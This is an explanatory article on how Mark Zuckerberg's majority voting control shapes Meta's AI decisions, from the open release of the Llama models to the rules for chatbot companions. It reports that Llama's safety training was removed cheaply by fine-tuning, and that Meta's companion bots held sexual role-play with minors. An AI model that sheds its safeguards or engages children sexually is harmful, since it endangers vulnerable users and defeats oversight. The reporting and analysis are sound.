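# Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta and the company's decisions on AI risk

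## How one shareholder came to control Meta

Meta Platforms is the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg founded it in 2004, when it was only Facebook, and he still runs it as chief executive and chairs its board. On an average day in December 2025 about 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps, and advertising supplied most of the $201 billion in revenue it took in that year. Meta also develops artificial intelligence. From 2023 it released a family of AI models named Llama for people to download, and in 2025 it set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability across nearly all fields. (Meta's own phrase, "personal superintelligence", means such AI working for each individual.)

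AI decisions of that kind can affect people who own no Meta stock and use none of its apps. At most large listed companies, the board can dismiss a chief executive who gets such decisions badly wrong, and the shareholders can replace the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg is the chief executive and also holds a majority of the shareholder votes. In April 2026 he held 60.8% of them, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document the company sends to shareholders before each annual meeting. The shares carrying those votes made up about 13.5% of the company.

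### Two classes of stock

Mark Zuckerberg holds 13.5% of Meta's stock but 60.8% of the votes because the company has dual-class shares. Class A stock, which anyone can buy on the Nasdaq exchange, has one vote per share, while Class B stock, which does not trade, has ten. A share of either class represents the same fraction of the company's value.

Facebook already had both classes of stock when it went public in May 2012. Zuckerberg's own shares carried only 28.2% of the votes, but he controlled 56.9% because a number of early investors and colleagues had signed their voting rights over to him, as TechCentral (2012) reported from the company's filing. Governance Intelligence, a trade publication, noted that the agreements restricted how he could use those votes on very large issues of new stock, and that some agreements would end if the owner sold the shares, or if Zuckerberg died or gave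 up active management.

Zuckerberg eventually stopped needing those agreements because of a rule about share sales. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when transferred, with exceptions for purposes such as estate planning and charity. When early employees and investors sold their Class B shares, each share therefore went from ten votes to one, and the remaining Class B holders gained a larger portion of the total vote. Facebook told investors in its 2012 listing document that Zuckerberg, for example, could keep a majority of the votes on his own if he held enough of his stock for long enough. That is roughly what happened, and by April 2026 he held 99.8% of all Class B stock.

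Meta's charter has no sunset clause that would end the extra votes on a set date. The law firm Maslon's *Facebook IPO Includes Insider-Friendly Corporate Governance Provisions* highlights a warning in the 2012 prospectus that, if Zuckerberg still controlled the company when he died, control might pass to a successor he had chosen.

How much Class B stock does it take to command a majority? Call *b* the fraction of all Meta shares that are Class B, so that the remaining 1 − *b* are Class A. Class B shares have 10*b* votes between them and Class A shares have 1 − *b*. The Class B share of the total vote is then

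10*b* / (10*b* + 1 − *b*)

and a majority means that this is greater than 1/2. Multiply both sides by twice the denominator and the condition becomes 20*b* > 10*b* + 1 − *b*, which is the same as 20*b* > 9*b* + 1. Take 9*b* from each side and what remains is 11*b* > 1, so *b* must be more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%. You can see it without algebra, too. At exactly one eleventh there are ten Class A shares for every Class B share, and ten votes face ten votes.

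Meta was well past that line in April 2026. It had 2,196,045,588 Class A shares and 342,377,716 Class B shares outstanding, which makes *b* about 13.5%. On those numbers, Zuckerberg's votes would fall to half if he sold roughly 110 million shares, close to a third of his holding, or if Meta issued about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, increasing their number by more than half. His share of the vote falls as Meta issues stock. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) puts his share at 60.6% in November 2026. Meta plans to stop the decline with a new Class C stock that has no votes.

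### What happened at the May 2026 meeting

Meta held its annual meeting online on May 27, 2026. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing that companies make after significant events, gives the number of shares that took part directly or by proxy. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

| Class | Shares represented | Votes per share | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
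| Class A | 1,758,006,749 | 1 | 1,758,006,749 | 33.9% |
| Class B | 342,307,492 | 10 | 3,423,074,920 | 66.1% |

If every Class A holder at the meeting had voted the same way on a question, they would have had about 34% of the votes and lost by nearly two to one. Even if every Class A share in existence had been voted that way, the total would have been only 39%.

One proposal on the agenda, from a pension plan at the investment firm NorthStar Asset Management, asked the board to move to one vote per share, phasing out the existing structure over perhaps seven years. It failed with 26% support, with 1,312,681,056 votes for and 3,647,675,248 against. Meta does not publish results by class of share (a proposal that it do so failed at the same meeting), so outsiders have to estimate how shareholders other than Zuckerberg voted. His shares carry about 3.42 billion votes. If he cast them all against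 the proposal, as the board recommended, other shareholders cast only about 229 million votes against it, and roughly 85% of their votes were in favour. NorthStar put the equivalent figure for 2025 at 88%.

The election of directors went the same way. Shareholders withheld 858,647,251 votes from John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor. Assuming that Zuckerberg voted for all the nominees, that is about 55% of the votes other shareholders cast. Elkann kept his seat, and would have kept it without Zuckerberg's votes. Meta elects directors by plurality, so when twelve people stand for twelve seats, all of them win and withheld votes have no effect. Companies whose votes are spread over many investors, with nobody in control, can use the same rule. But many of them also require a director who fails to win a majority to offer to resign, and their boards have to worry that angry investors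 will run rival candidates the next year. At Meta, a rival candidate would need Zuckerberg's votes.

### Who decides what

Meta is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law gives shareholders a few powers. They elect directors and can remove them. They vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, the document that sets out the company's basic structure, after the board proposes them. They can also submit proposals like NorthStar's, but most of these are requests that the board may ignore even if they pass. The board holds the remaining powers and in practice leaves the chief executive to run the business. Under Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025), only the board can appoint a chief executive, who then picks the other officers. The board advises management, monitors its performance and approves significant transactions.

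Releasing an AI model is a product decision made by management, and Delaware law does not require a shareholder vote on it, at Meta or any other company. Investors have used annual meetings to ask Meta for reports about AI, but they have never voted on a particular model. For most of the period since 2017, the board's role was also oversight, until Meta promised in 2026 to give it a say over releases. As of that spring, the audit and privacy committee oversaw product compliance, including generative AI, while the risk and strategy committee reviewed the company's technology plans. The board had set up both committees in June 2025, and Meta reported that the risk and strategy committee met twice that year.

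Some of Zuckerberg's power over AI at Meta comes from his job as chief executive rather than from his shares. A chief executive can set the strategy, hire the head of a laboratory, and choose which models to release and on what terms. Satya Nadella has these powers at Microsoft, though he owns only a tiny fraction of its stock.

Because of Zuckerberg's votes, nobody can take those powers away. If Meta's directors decided that a planned release was reckless and he refused to call it off, they could legally dismiss him immediately. But while Class B stock has a majority of the votes, Meta's shareholders can act by written consent, without waiting for a meeting, and they can remove directors without giving a reason and fill the empty seats. Zuckerberg could sign a document, install a new board, and have that board give him his job back. No Meta board has tested this, and directors who expect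 to be replaced have little reason to try. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) records that in October 2026 a group of Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes between them, used written consent to approve the charter change for the Class C stock.

His votes also let him block a takeover he opposes. Any change of control needs separate approval from the Class B holders as long as that class has at least 35% of the votes. By the formula above, it needs only about 5.1% of all shares to reach that threshold. If he lost his majority of the votes, the charter would divide the board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so outside investors would need two annual meetings to replace most of it.

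Nasdaq treats Meta as a controlled company, meaning one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. The exchange excuses such companies from having a majority of independent directors, a compensation committee or an independent process for nominating the board. Facebook used this exemption in 2012 to have its full board choose the nominees. Meta now follows the ordinary rules voluntarily. Eleven of its twelve directors count as independent, which under exchange rules means that they have no material tie to the company's management, and a committee of independent directors recommends nominees. Meta told investors in its annual report for 2024 that it could start using the exemptions again.

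Being classed as "independent" also means little here. The exchange's test concerns a director's ties to the company, and directors who pass it still depend on Zuckerberg for re-election. Peggy Alford chairs the nominating committee and counts as independent. From 2017 to 2019 she was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation Zuckerberg founded with his wife.

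Meta's board argues that the structure lets directors and managers concentrate on the long term, and that the independent directors, led by the former diplomat Robert Kimmitt, act as a counterweight to Zuckerberg. The first argument has some merit, because a chief executive whom nobody can fire can fund a money-losing project for a decade. Some such projects turn out well, though the structure also protects him when they don't. The second argument is harder to accept, because Kimmitt and his colleagues keep their seats only as long as Zuckerberg wants them there. They can still question him, delay him and embarrass him by resigning, which may sometimes be enough to restrain him.

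### Why nobody can take back released weights

An AI model like Meta's is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well at a task such as predicting the next word in a text. Anyone with the finished file and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

A developer can keep the file to itself and let outsiders use the model only through its own products or interface, which is called a closed model. Or it can publish the file for download, which is called open weights. Meta usually calls this "open source", although many programmers reserve that term for releases with fewer licence restrictions and more information about how the developer made the model.

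The developer of a closed model keeps some control after launch. It can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, fix a flaw discovered after release, or shut the model down. Meta can do none of this with a downloaded copy, which runs out of its sight on someone else's machine and can easily be copied again. The person who downloaded the model can also train it a little further, until it stops refusing the requests Meta trained it to refuse. Meta's licence may forbid this, and Meta may delete the file from its own site, but existing copies remain. The same permanence appeals to people who build on open weights, because no company can later take the model away from them.

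Most checks on a chief executive work after the fact. Shareholders meet once a year, and lawsuits take longer. That is too late for released model weights, which cannot be recalled. If the weights turned out to give real help to someone building a weapon, the people responsible could lose their jobs, but the weights would still be available. Who controls Meta therefore matters a good deal, because the useful check is one that operates before the release.

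### The limits that remain

Delaware law limits how Zuckerberg can use his control. Directors of a Delaware company owe it duties of care and loyalty, and a controlling shareholder also has duties to the other shareholders. Investors who think these duties have been breached can sue in the state's Court of Chancery, where judges look most closely at deals that give the controller something the other shareholders don't get. Union pension funds and other investors made a complaint of this kind in October 2026, when they sued to stop the Class C plan. Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* describes the case as a proposed class action against Zuckerberg and the company's directors.

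Courts would probably review a decision to release a model less strictly. Delaware courts generally defer to directors who informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith, even when the decision went badly. Directors can be liable for failing to oversee the company at all, but such claims are hard to prove and slow to resolve. In 2021 shareholders sued Meta's directors and officers over the company's handling of user data, including the events behind a 2018 scandal. The case ended with a $190 million settlement in November 2025. Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, so a member of the public harmed by a model would need some other kind of claim.

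Regulators have more power over Meta where a law applies. The US Federal Trade Commission ended its own inquiry into the data scandal with a $5 billion penalty and an order that took effect in April 2020. The order requires members of Meta's audit and privacy committee to meet its standard of independence, regardless of what Nasdaq allows a controlled company to do. The European Union's AI Act and its rules for online platforms also bind Meta. Zuckerberg can't use his votes to remove these requirements, but they limit only the conduct that lawmakers thought to cover.

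The researchers who build Meta's models also have some leverage, because their skills are scarce. *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Local 10, says Meta's costs were rising partly because it had hired AI experts at "eye-popping compensation levels". A researcher who objects to a release cannot block it but can leave for a rival, and if enough colleagues do the same, the next model will come late or turn out worse. It is difficult to tell from outside how often researchers leave over safety rather than money or boredom.

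The share price affects employees as well as investors. At the end of 2025, Meta's employees were waiting to receive about 115 million shares as part of their pay. Zuckerberg loses about $342 million on paper for every dollar the price falls. He therefore has reasons to care about investors' reactions. On October 29, 2025, the stock fell in after-hours trading when Meta warned that its expenses would grow much faster in 2026. NorthStar put the total loss in market value at $214 billion. The cost of AI alarmed investors, but nothing suggests they were reacting to danger to the public, and their concern about costs might just as easily push Meta to release products sooner to earn some of the money back. The fall did not end the spending. A year later, on Rijo's reading of Meta's own forecasts, the company needed to raise hundreds of billions of dollars more.

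## Dismissing warnings of catastrophe and releasing Llama, 2017 to 2024

On July 23, 2017, Zuckerberg took questions from Facebook users in a live video. One user had just watched an interview in which Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, named AI as his largest fear for the future, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. Zuckerberg said he was "really optimistic" and didn't understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios" (World Economic Forum, 2017). In the same answer, he called such talk "pretty irresponsible" (Fortune, 2017).

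Zuckerberg said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars that won't have accidents, a remark that IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight* described as a dig at Tesla. He also said that people shouldn't call for a slowdown in AI progress, according to TechCentral. Musk replied on Twitter two days later that he had discussed this with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited".

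Neither man argued very well. Zuckerberg's point about cars answers someone who opposes all AI, but Musk was developing self-driving cars himself and wanted governments to regulate AI. Zuckerberg gave no reason for thinking a catastrophe unlikely, and Musk gave none in his tweet for disagreeing. The exchange didn't commit Facebook to anything, but Zuckerberg still held much the same view seven years later, when he gave away the most capable model his company had built.

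Yann LeCun, whom Zuckerberg had recruited in 2013 to run Facebook's AI research, agreed with him. In June 2023, LeCun dismissed AI "doomers" as "preposterous", Fortune (2023) reported. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were both by then warning publicly that AI could endanger humanity.

### LLaMA goes to researchers, then to everyone

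Meta had two embarrassing AI releases before its first Llama model. In August 2022 it released BlenderBot, a chatbot that told users Donald Trump was still president. That November it released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, and withdrew it after three days because it made up citations and produced confident-sounding nonsense. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later, which made Meta look slow.

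The New York Times (2023), citing people who were there, reported that LeCun told Zuckerberg in the lunch queue at headquarters that Meta should match OpenAI's technology. Zuckerberg told LeCun at dinner that he was probably right. LeCun's researchers in Paris had a language model nearly ready, then called Genesis, and wanted to publish it openly. Meta's legal and policy teams objected. They reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation after the 2016 election, and argued that Meta would take the blame if someone misused the model. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned him that open release could attract regulators who were already targeting the company.

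In late January 2023, Zuckerberg told executives in his office that he had decided to reorganise Meta, move hundreds of employees and speed up the company's work on AI. On February 24, Meta announced the Paris model under the new name LLaMA. *Mark Zuckerberg responds to the ChatGPT A.I. race with a new offering* (Wagner and Bass, 2023) presented the launch as his answer to ChatGPT.

The lawyers had won some restrictions on the release. Researchers had to apply for LLaMA, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta sent the weights to about 4,000 of them and soon had more than 100,000 requests. Within days somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan, and they spread. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried the files, with little effect.

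Meta had reason to expect a leak. If each of 4,000 recipients had only a one in a thousand chance of passing the files on, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaked them would be 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but it would have to be far lower for the plan to look safe. Vetting people works for secrets held by a few dozen. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later compared the arrangement to Swiss cheese.

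### Llama 2, on purpose

After the leak, anyone who wanted LLaMA could have it, and Meta saw how many people wanted it. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, describes messages to Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, from developers who wanted a model they could adapt and own. The company's leaders began to debate in weekly calls whether to release the next model openly.

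LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led the research lab, wanted a wide release. They expected outside developers to improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone. Other executives asked how Meta would ever charge for something it had given away, and what would happen legally if someone used the model for "a hacking spree". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the product side of generative AI, recalled that Zuckerberg spoke to everybody who was for, against or in the middle. LeCun has given two accounts of how Zuckerberg then ended the debate. In one, Zuckerberg said, "Okay, we're just going to do it." LeCun gave the other at a Paris technology conference after he had left Meta, and named Bosworth as his main ally. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that, in this account, Zuckerberg announced that Llama 2 would be open and then said, "Tell me how."

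Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, with Microsoft as its partner. Businesses could use it for free, but any company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, a clause aimed at Meta's largest rivals. Meta did not release the training data. Zuckerberg publicly justified the release by saying that openness "would unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2023). Meta said that outside testers had attacked the model before launch to find its weaknesses, and that developers everywhere would now find and fix more. It also published a policy forbidding criminal and military uses.

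### Llama 3.1 and the commercial case

Until mid-2024, Meta had mostly published things that its rivals had already surpassed. Llama 2, for example, was a generation behind the best closed models. On July 23, 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), nearly six times as many as the largest Llama 2. It matched or beat the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks, Goldman reports, so Meta was now giving everyone a model about as capable as any on sale.

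The same day, Zuckerberg published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", in which he made a commercial case and a safety case. The commercial case is the more careful of the two and has four steps.

1. Meta's apps run on phones that Apple and Google control, and Zuckerberg resented the rules and fees that came with them. If Meta came to rely on a rival's AI, it would be in the same position again.
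2. A model of its own would not be enough. Meta also wanted the tools, specialised chips and cheaper ways of running the model that grow up around a widely used standard, as they did around Linux, the free operating system. Outsiders build those things only for a model that they can use.
3. Competition is so close that giving away any one model sacrifices a lead of a few months at most.
4. Meta earns its money from advertising. Free weights would ruin a company that sells access to its models, but they cost Meta no sales.

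The first step is a reason to build a model, or to make sure that good open ones exist. Only the second is a reason for Meta to publish its own, and for a while events supported it. By late 2024 developers had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that more than 90% of the open models then in use were based on Llama. Llama had lost its lead by August 2025, when a model from the Chinese company Alibaba was the top-ranked open model on a popular leaderboard, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts led by Bengio.

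The last two steps describe Meta's situation in 2024. A company that is behind gives up little by publishing, and The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) noted doubters who thought Meta had embraced openness because it came late. If Meta took the lead, or began to sell access to its models, the same reasoning would favor stopping. Meta did later release a closed model, before Zuckerberg promised open weights again in a 2026 essay. In 2024, outsiders disagreed about whether the strategy made economic sense. The Berkeley business professor Abhishek Nagaraj told Goldman that it was "hard to justify", while the analyst Shweta Khajuria called it "a stroke of genius". Meta expected to spend up to $40 billion on capital projects that year. Shareholders other than Zuckerberg owned most of the company, so they were paying for most of the experiment.

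### The safety case

Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer than closed ones, not merely that the risk of open weights was tolerable. He first distinguished unintentional harm from intentional harm. Unintentional harm happens when a system does damage that the people running it never wanted, such as by giving bad medical advice or, in what he called science fiction scenarios, by pursuing a goal in a way that is catastrophic for humanity. Intentional harm happens when someone uses a model to hurt people.

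Zuckerberg wrote that unintentional harm covers most of what people worry about, and that openness helps because many outsiders can inspect an open system. He had a point about inspection. Outside researchers can run experiments on downloaded weights that no company would allow on a closed model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that this makes it more likely, though not certain, that somebody will find the flaws. But his argument relied on the record of open-source software, and the comparison is weak in two ways. Programmers can read source code line by line, but they can't read a model's 405 billion weights that way. And when volunteers find a security flaw in Linux, a fix reaches most users as a routine update, whereas the developer of an open model can't make anyone install a new version. Finding a flaw also makes it easier to exploit in the copies that nobody updates.

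Zuckerberg's starting point on intentional harm was a comparison with search engines. Models learn from text already on the internet, so he asked whether a model would help a criminal more than Google would. Meta tried to measure this in an exercise described in its technical paper on Llama 3. Small teams planned a fictional chemical or biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using Llama, and Meta found no significant difference between them. This is real evidence about the model Meta was releasing, but it doesn't show how much a more capable model would help. The comparison with search also becomes less useful as models move from supplying information to carrying out tasks.

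Another problem with the comparison is that small increases in risk add up over repeated releases. Policy analysts call the danger added by one release its marginal risk. If each of ten releases raised the chance of some kind of attack by 5% over the one before, no single increase would look alarming, but the chance would end up 63% higher. The same international report warns about this kind of accumulation.

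Zuckerberg accepted that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms, but he argued that large actors would hold small ones in check. Governments and big institutions have more computing power, he said, so they would win if everyone had models of a similar generation. He pointed to Meta's social networks, where the company's AI catches spammers and fraudsters who use weaker systems.

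The rest of the argument depends on this step, which holds for some threats and not others. On Facebook, Meta controls the platform that attackers and defenders both use. It sees the attackers' posts, can delete them, and can tolerate missing a few. A hospital with old software lacks these advantages. A new pathogen would be even harder to defend against, because the attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months however much computing power the government has. The defenders' advantage may also depend more on closed models than Zuckerberg acknowledged. If the best models stay closed for a time, defenders can use them to find weaknesses before attackers get anything as good, but publishing a frontier model on the first day removes that head start.

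Finally, he argued that keeping models closed wouldn't keep them from a powerful state like China, because its spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive, while American start-ups and universities would go without. He was right that security at AI companies was poor. Still, as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also says that data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Publishing the weights spares a state the risk of trying to steal them and failing. Openness also didn't preserve the American lead. Siegler, a technology columnist, quotes a New York Times report that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its advanced 2025 chatbot "thanks in part to Meta's open source code". DeepSeek and Alibaba then published strong open models of their own, so an American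 company denies others less by withholding its weights today than it would have in 2023.

### Objections at the time, and Meta's replies

The most detailed official complaint came on June 6, 2023, six weeks before Llama 2, when Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of a Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak. They granted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they wrote that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before a release that was bound to spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). As an example, they said ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a son who needs money, while LLaMA complied.

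The senators also asked who had been consulted about the risk, how Meta had made the decision, and whether it had any policy on when a model should stay private. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat beyond reaffirming Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach". Several experts told VentureBeat that the letter itself was a threat to open-source AI. Meta published such a policy, its Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, about twenty months and several model releases after the letter.

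Llama 2 had the safety training that LLaMA lacked and refused many dangerous requests, but this training was easy to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to models, collects the experiments. One group removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing, by adjusting a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights alone. Another group needed about a hundred examples. A third found that even further training on harmless material weakened a model's refusals. The weakness isn't peculiar to open weights. Researchers also stripped the protections from a closed model whose owner let customers train it, though a company that finds this happening can close the service.

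During these years, Meta replied that it tested its models before release, that its licence forbade abuse, and that it offered software to filter the models' inputs and outputs. The testing has value because a model that cannot help build a weapon still cannot do so after someone removes its refusals. But people who want to misuse a model can ignore the licence and leave out the filters.

Meta's terms prohibited using Llama for military purposes or espionage, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted it for military use. The report, published in Dawn as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), described a paper by six researchers, some of them from institutes under the Chinese army's main research academy. They had turned an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Researchers at a state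 aviation company had used Llama 2 in work on jamming enemy electronics, and another paper described its use in policing. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said that the army's use was unauthorised. Pineau pointed out that ChatBIT had been trained on only 100,000 military dialogues, "a drop in the ocean", and a Meta spokesperson said that one outdated American model was irrelevant compared with China's own spending.

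Those replies are reasonable about ChatBIT, which may never have left the laboratory, but they are a weaker defence of Meta's release policy. The licence is not a safeguard if a foreign army can ignore it and Meta can do nothing about it, and Meta can't call a model out of date when the next release is at the frontier. The same month, Meta changed its rules to let US government agencies use Llama, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore.

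In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviewed models with widely available weights and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, though it advised the government to build up its ability to monitor them and step in. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and later became a major funder of AI safety work, took a similar position. He told Goldman that he was not against open models, but added, "I don't think it's appropriate to keep releasing ever more powerful versions."

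### What harm followed

The best-documented misuse of Llama since then is propaganda. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future published *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, a study of a covert Russian network that had set up more than 300 fake news and political websites that year. An American living in Moscow very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence. Some articles still contained remarks from the AI that had rewritten them, including one that mentioned a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. The analysts concluded from such remarks and the operator's own statements that the network was probably running uncensored versions of a small Llama 3 model on its own servers.

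Open weights gave a hostile group here a copy of the model that no company could cut off, which a closed model would not have done. It is less clear how much that helped them. Recorded Future also judged that the altered models hampered the network, because removing a model's restraints can make it worse at following instructions, which is how the telltale remarks came to be published. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or drawn any mention on social media. The stories that spread mostly relied on faked videos and friendly influencers, and the network used Llama to produce the filler around them.

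Altered models have become very common. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 on that platform in July 2026 that were labelled as having had their guardrails removed. They come from many developers. The count shows that people do strip the safeguards, but it doesn't measure how many people did harm with the models, and some users simply dislike being refused.

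Opinion on cyberattacks was shifting by the autumn of 2026. Lambert, a longtime defender of open models, wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a rush of critical software vulnerabilities known as "Black October". He treated it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI, from closed as well as open models, started to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working, which slightly supports Zuckerberg's claim that well-equipped defenders can cope.

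Developers have meanwhile looked for safeguards that still work after users download a model. The most promising is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for users to bring out later. One study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found this ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, although it can also remove some useful knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update had called such techniques immature months earlier.

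No known catastrophe has come from Llama or any other open model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cautions that this absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety", but that overstates the point a little, since more than two years of wide use is some evidence that Llama 3.1 was not dangerous enough to cause a disaster. Zuckerberg's judgement about that model has held up so far. This tells us much less about his reasons, because the people he called irresponsible in 2017 were worried about systems far more capable than Llama 3.1. Open models now trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so someone will probably soon be able to download a model that can do to a hospital network whatever the best closed models can do today.

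### How far the decision was his alone

Zuckerberg's senior scientists supported open release, which he neither thought up nor imposed on them. LeCun had asked about it before he took the job in 2013, and Zuckerberg told him not to worry, since Facebook already published much of its software. In 2023 LeCun, Pineau and Bosworth all argued for it. "The platform that will win will be the open one," LeCun said in an interview that the NZ Herald carried. The next layer of management shared this belief. Manohar Paluri, a vice president of generative AI, told a Fortune conference in 2024 that it was "ridiculous" to imagine shutting AI away behind a paid interface. At least after the first model, LeCun did more to argue for open release than to build the models. He has said that a separate product group built Llama 2, 3 and 4, as The Decoder reported.

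Internal dissent came mostly from lawyers and policy staff, who reportedly feared blame, regulators, lawsuits and lost revenue. The hypothetical hacking spree came up as a legal problem for Meta. No published account describes a senior person at the company arguing in those meetings that an open model might one day help to kill a large number of people, although Hinton and others were saying so on television at the time. Newstead could warn Zuckerberg but could not block him. Her side's one success was the restricted release of LLaMA, and the restriction lasted about a week.

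Goldman and The New York Times both had sources in or near the room, but neither mentions the board approving, reviewing or even hearing about the release of LLaMA or Llama 2. That is weak evidence that the board wasn't involved, since boards meet in private and Zuckerberg, who chairs this one, may well have briefed the directors. But the board had not yet set up its risk and strategy committee, and at least one director at the time, the investor Marc Andreessen, loudly opposed restrictions on open AI. In a formal vote in 2023, the board would very likely have sided with Zuckerberg.

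Clegg thought all this was a strength. He told Goldman that Zuckerberg was one of the few founders still running a big technology company, and that this gave Meta "a very short line of command". It let the company go from a leaked research model to a free commercial one in under five months. It also meant the policy could change as soon as Zuckerberg changed his mind. He had said in 2024 that Meta might one day stop releasing its models' weights openly, and in July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

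## Chatbot companions and minors

The arguments over Llama were mostly about possible future harm. In the same years, Meta put chatbots into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Some of its staff warned that the chatbots would hold sexual conversations with children, and reporters later showed that they did. The evidence of Zuckerberg's part in setting the chatbots' rules is unusually detailed, though nearly all of it is second-hand.

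Meta offers a general assistant, Meta AI, and many characters, also called companions, that chat like a friend or partner. Meta made some of the characters, and users made many more. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), product staff hoped people would want help with holidays and homework, but most wanted company, often with romantic overtones. The newspaper spoke to people who had worked on the bots, saw some documents from the time, and held hundreds of test conversations.

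The other main source is a lawsuit. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms, and Meta had to hand over employees' emails and messages. Torrez's office filed a selection of them in January 2026, a week before the trial, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) publicized them. Aaj TV's reprint, *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), has a misleading headline, because no court had said this. One side in the lawsuit had selected the messages, and Zuckerberg wrote none of them.

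### What staff asked for and what Zuckerberg decided

In 2023, hackers at the Defcon conference competed to make various companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals', and also duller. The Wall Street Journal reported that product managers then told staff Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta loosened its rules and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that adults would get access to sexualised underage characters and that children would get access to bots that would role-play sex with them.

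In the New Mexico messages from January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that offering adults romantic characters who were under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them.

Zuckerberg seems to have sided with them on that point. In February, an employee whose name the filing redacts relayed that Zuckerberg thought adults should not have romances with underage characters, and that the bots should not have explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a meeting on February 20, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to talk about "choice and non-censorship", and to let adults have racier conversations. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the state was "cherry-picking documents", and that even those showed Zuckerberg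 ordering limits to protect minors.

Stone is right about the February message, but the limits it describes were narrow. They did not clearly cover 16- and 17-year-olds, and they applied to explicit conversation, while messages from March 2024 describe staff building "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. Meta's rules already made an exception for explicit content in romantic role-play, so keeping romance and sex apart would have been difficult.

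In the most damaging claim about Zuckerberg, also from the March messages, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark's decision". This is one employee telling another what managers said Zuckerberg had decided. He may well have decided it, but managers may also have used his name to end an argument. In the replies that Reuters printed, Stone disputed the state's account in general but did not address this message.

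Nick Clegg praised Meta's short chain of command on Llama but was unhappy with its result for chatbot companions. In an email the state filed, he worried that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked "Is that really what we want these products to be known for" and predicted a backlash.

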